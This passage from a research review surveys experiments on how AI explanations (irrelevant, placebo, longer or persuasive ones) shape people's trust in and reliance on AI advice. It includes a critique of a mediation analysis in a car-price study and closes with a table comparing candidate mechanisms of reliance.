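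An explanation does not always make a system seem competent, and a poor one can have the opposite effect. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people who saw poor explanations of a video-recognition system agreed with it less than people who saw none, although the system was equally accurate for both groups. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* said they took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the system was unreliable.

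These results rule out the idea that any text works as a competence cue, but people may still accept an explanation as a sign of competence unless they notice something wrong with it. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, random highlighting ranked above a bare recommendation but below real highlighting. People can't notice a flaw without some knowledge of the subject. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time when the task was anonymised to keep them from using their own intuitions, compared with 54.3% in the ordinary version.

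An explanation can also be irrelevant without being obviously wrong. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 students logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly chose "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Students were less accurate when right answers came with irrelevant explanations than with good ones, but not significantly less confident.

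The bad explanation may have led some students to reject the chatbot's correct answer. This is more likely than Cabitza and colleagues' suggestion that students were satisfied with the explanation and so did not check the answer, because students who accepted the answer without checking would have been right. The good and bad explanations accompanied different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could also have contributed.

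Placebo explanations may also affect language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had models read explanations for energy forecasts. An explanation written for a different forecast raised the models' stated confidence about as much as the matching one. This is a reason for caution when using models to evaluate explanations, but it is weak evidence about people.

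### Longer explanations

Readers may also take length as a sign of competence, and length is easier to vary than content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length in part of a study with 301 people. Participants saw a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or no reasons. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

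In the combined results for all three models tested, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. The models' own internal probabilities did much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

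Koch (2026) interprets this in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* to mean that people take length as a sign of expertise. That is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasons. Someone who weighed each reason but knew too little to spot the false ones would become more confident in both right and wrong answers. A better test would give the same reasons in more words. If confidence still rose, length itself would be the likely cause.

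The experiment also shows that people can benefit from an informative cue. They were much less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not answer more questions correctly themselves, probably because recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people find a better one.

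*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations while keeping their length similar. It asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or students' grades, and found that the wording had no clear effect on accuracy.

### Trust and responsibility in the car-price experiment

In a study published in 2026, Matschak and colleagues tried to measure what happens between reading an explanation and following the advice. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers altered some of the car data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, which showed the features of the car that had most influenced it.

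The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a participant gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, in which a participant replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one. After all twelve cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the relationship between perceived transparency and harmful switches into three paths. The figures are in standard deviations:

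| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Direct | – | −0.255 |
| Total | 0.211 + 0.217 − 0.255 | +0.173 |

In this model, transparency directly reduces harmful switches, perhaps by helping people notice errors. But it also raises trust and moves responsibility to the AI, and together these effects outweigh the direct benefit. Neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicts helpful switches.

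Higher ratings of transparency were directly associated with fewer harmful switches, but the explanations themselves did not measurably reduce them. Based on the paper's correlations, people who received explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches out of twelve than people who didn't (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.7). The correlations also show only small differences in trust and responsibility, which could easily be due to chance.

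### Why mediation analysis cannot establish a mechanism

This is called mediation analysis because it looks for mediators, variables through which a cause affects an outcome. Its weakness here is that the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not trust, responsibility or perceived transparency. People who trusted the AI more may have differed from the others in many ways.

Suppose half of the participants know little about cars, rate the AI's competence at 6 out of 7 and make two harmful switches each. The other half know cars well, rate its competence at 2 and make none. Trust then predicts harmful switches perfectly. But raising the second half's trust might change nothing, because they would still know enough about cars to catch the AI's errors. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and experience with AI, but not for knowledge of cars.

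The order of events is also uncertain, because participants gave their ratings after all twelve decisions. Someone who had followed the AI several times might have called it competent to justify having done so. The plausibility ratings in the trolley experiment have the same problem. Matschak and colleagues also tested a model in which trust and responsibility influence each other, and it fitted only slightly worse, so the data barely distinguish between the two models.

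The direct path from perceived transparency to harmful switches calls for particular caution, because the estimate is negative only when the model compares people with equal trust and equal views of responsibility. Without those adjustments, higher perceived transparency went with slightly more harmful switches. Transparency and trust were so closely related (a correlation of 0.77) that few people rated the AI high on one and low on the other, and those few largely determine the estimate.

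A stronger test would randomly vary the mediator, people's sense of responsibility. Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users that final authority remains with them, or requiring them to justify changing their answer. An experiment could tell half of the people with explanations and half of those without that they have final authority. If explanations mislead people by shifting responsibility, this notice should reduce harmful switches more among people who see explanations. If it reduced them equally in both groups, it would probably just be making people more careful.

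In the trial with expert analysts, just over half of the participants considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. This suggests that an AI can have a large influence without responsibility shifting to it.

### What each mechanism predicts

The clearest way to separate the mechanisms is to keep the recommendation the same and change what comes with it. The table compares each kind of argument with the recommendation alone. The last column compares an answer that omits a decisive drawback, such as a fund's high fees, with an equally long answer that mentions it.

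Invalid arguments are the best way to tell whether people weigh the evidence in advice or treat its text as a sign of competence, but results so far are mixed. When Danry and colleagues tested explanations of headlines, logically invalid ones were less misleading for false headlines but not clearly so for true ones. Omissions that the advice doesn't disclose are less useful here, because a missing reason can mislead even someone who carefully weighs every stated one. To test whether people overlook missing information, researchers would also need to prompt some participants to think about the missing fact.

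| Mechanism | Bare advice | Sound argument | Invalid argument | Silent omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh the argument as evidence | Reliance depends on how accurate the AI seems | Higher reliance | Little or no increase, and possibly a fall, if people spot the flaw | Higher reliance, because the stated reasons look better |
| People take text as a sign of competence | Lowest reliance | Higher reliance | About as high as with a sound argument | No change if the length and tone stay the same |
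| Checking costs too much | People accept errors that are costly to find | Fewer accepted errors only if the argument makes checking easier | People reject it only if the flaw is easy to find | Higher reliance if the missing fact is costly to find |
| Advice relieves a hard choice | High reliance when the choice is hard | No increase | No increase | Little change |
| Responsibility shifts to the AI | Reliance depends on whether the AI seems able to share responsibility | Higher reliance if the AI seems more like a decision-maker | Higher reliance if it still seems like one | Little change |
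| People overlook what is absent | People may not think of reasons against the advice | Higher reliance if the argument mentions only advantages | Depends on whether the flaw is visible in the text | Higher reliance until something reminds people of the missing fact |
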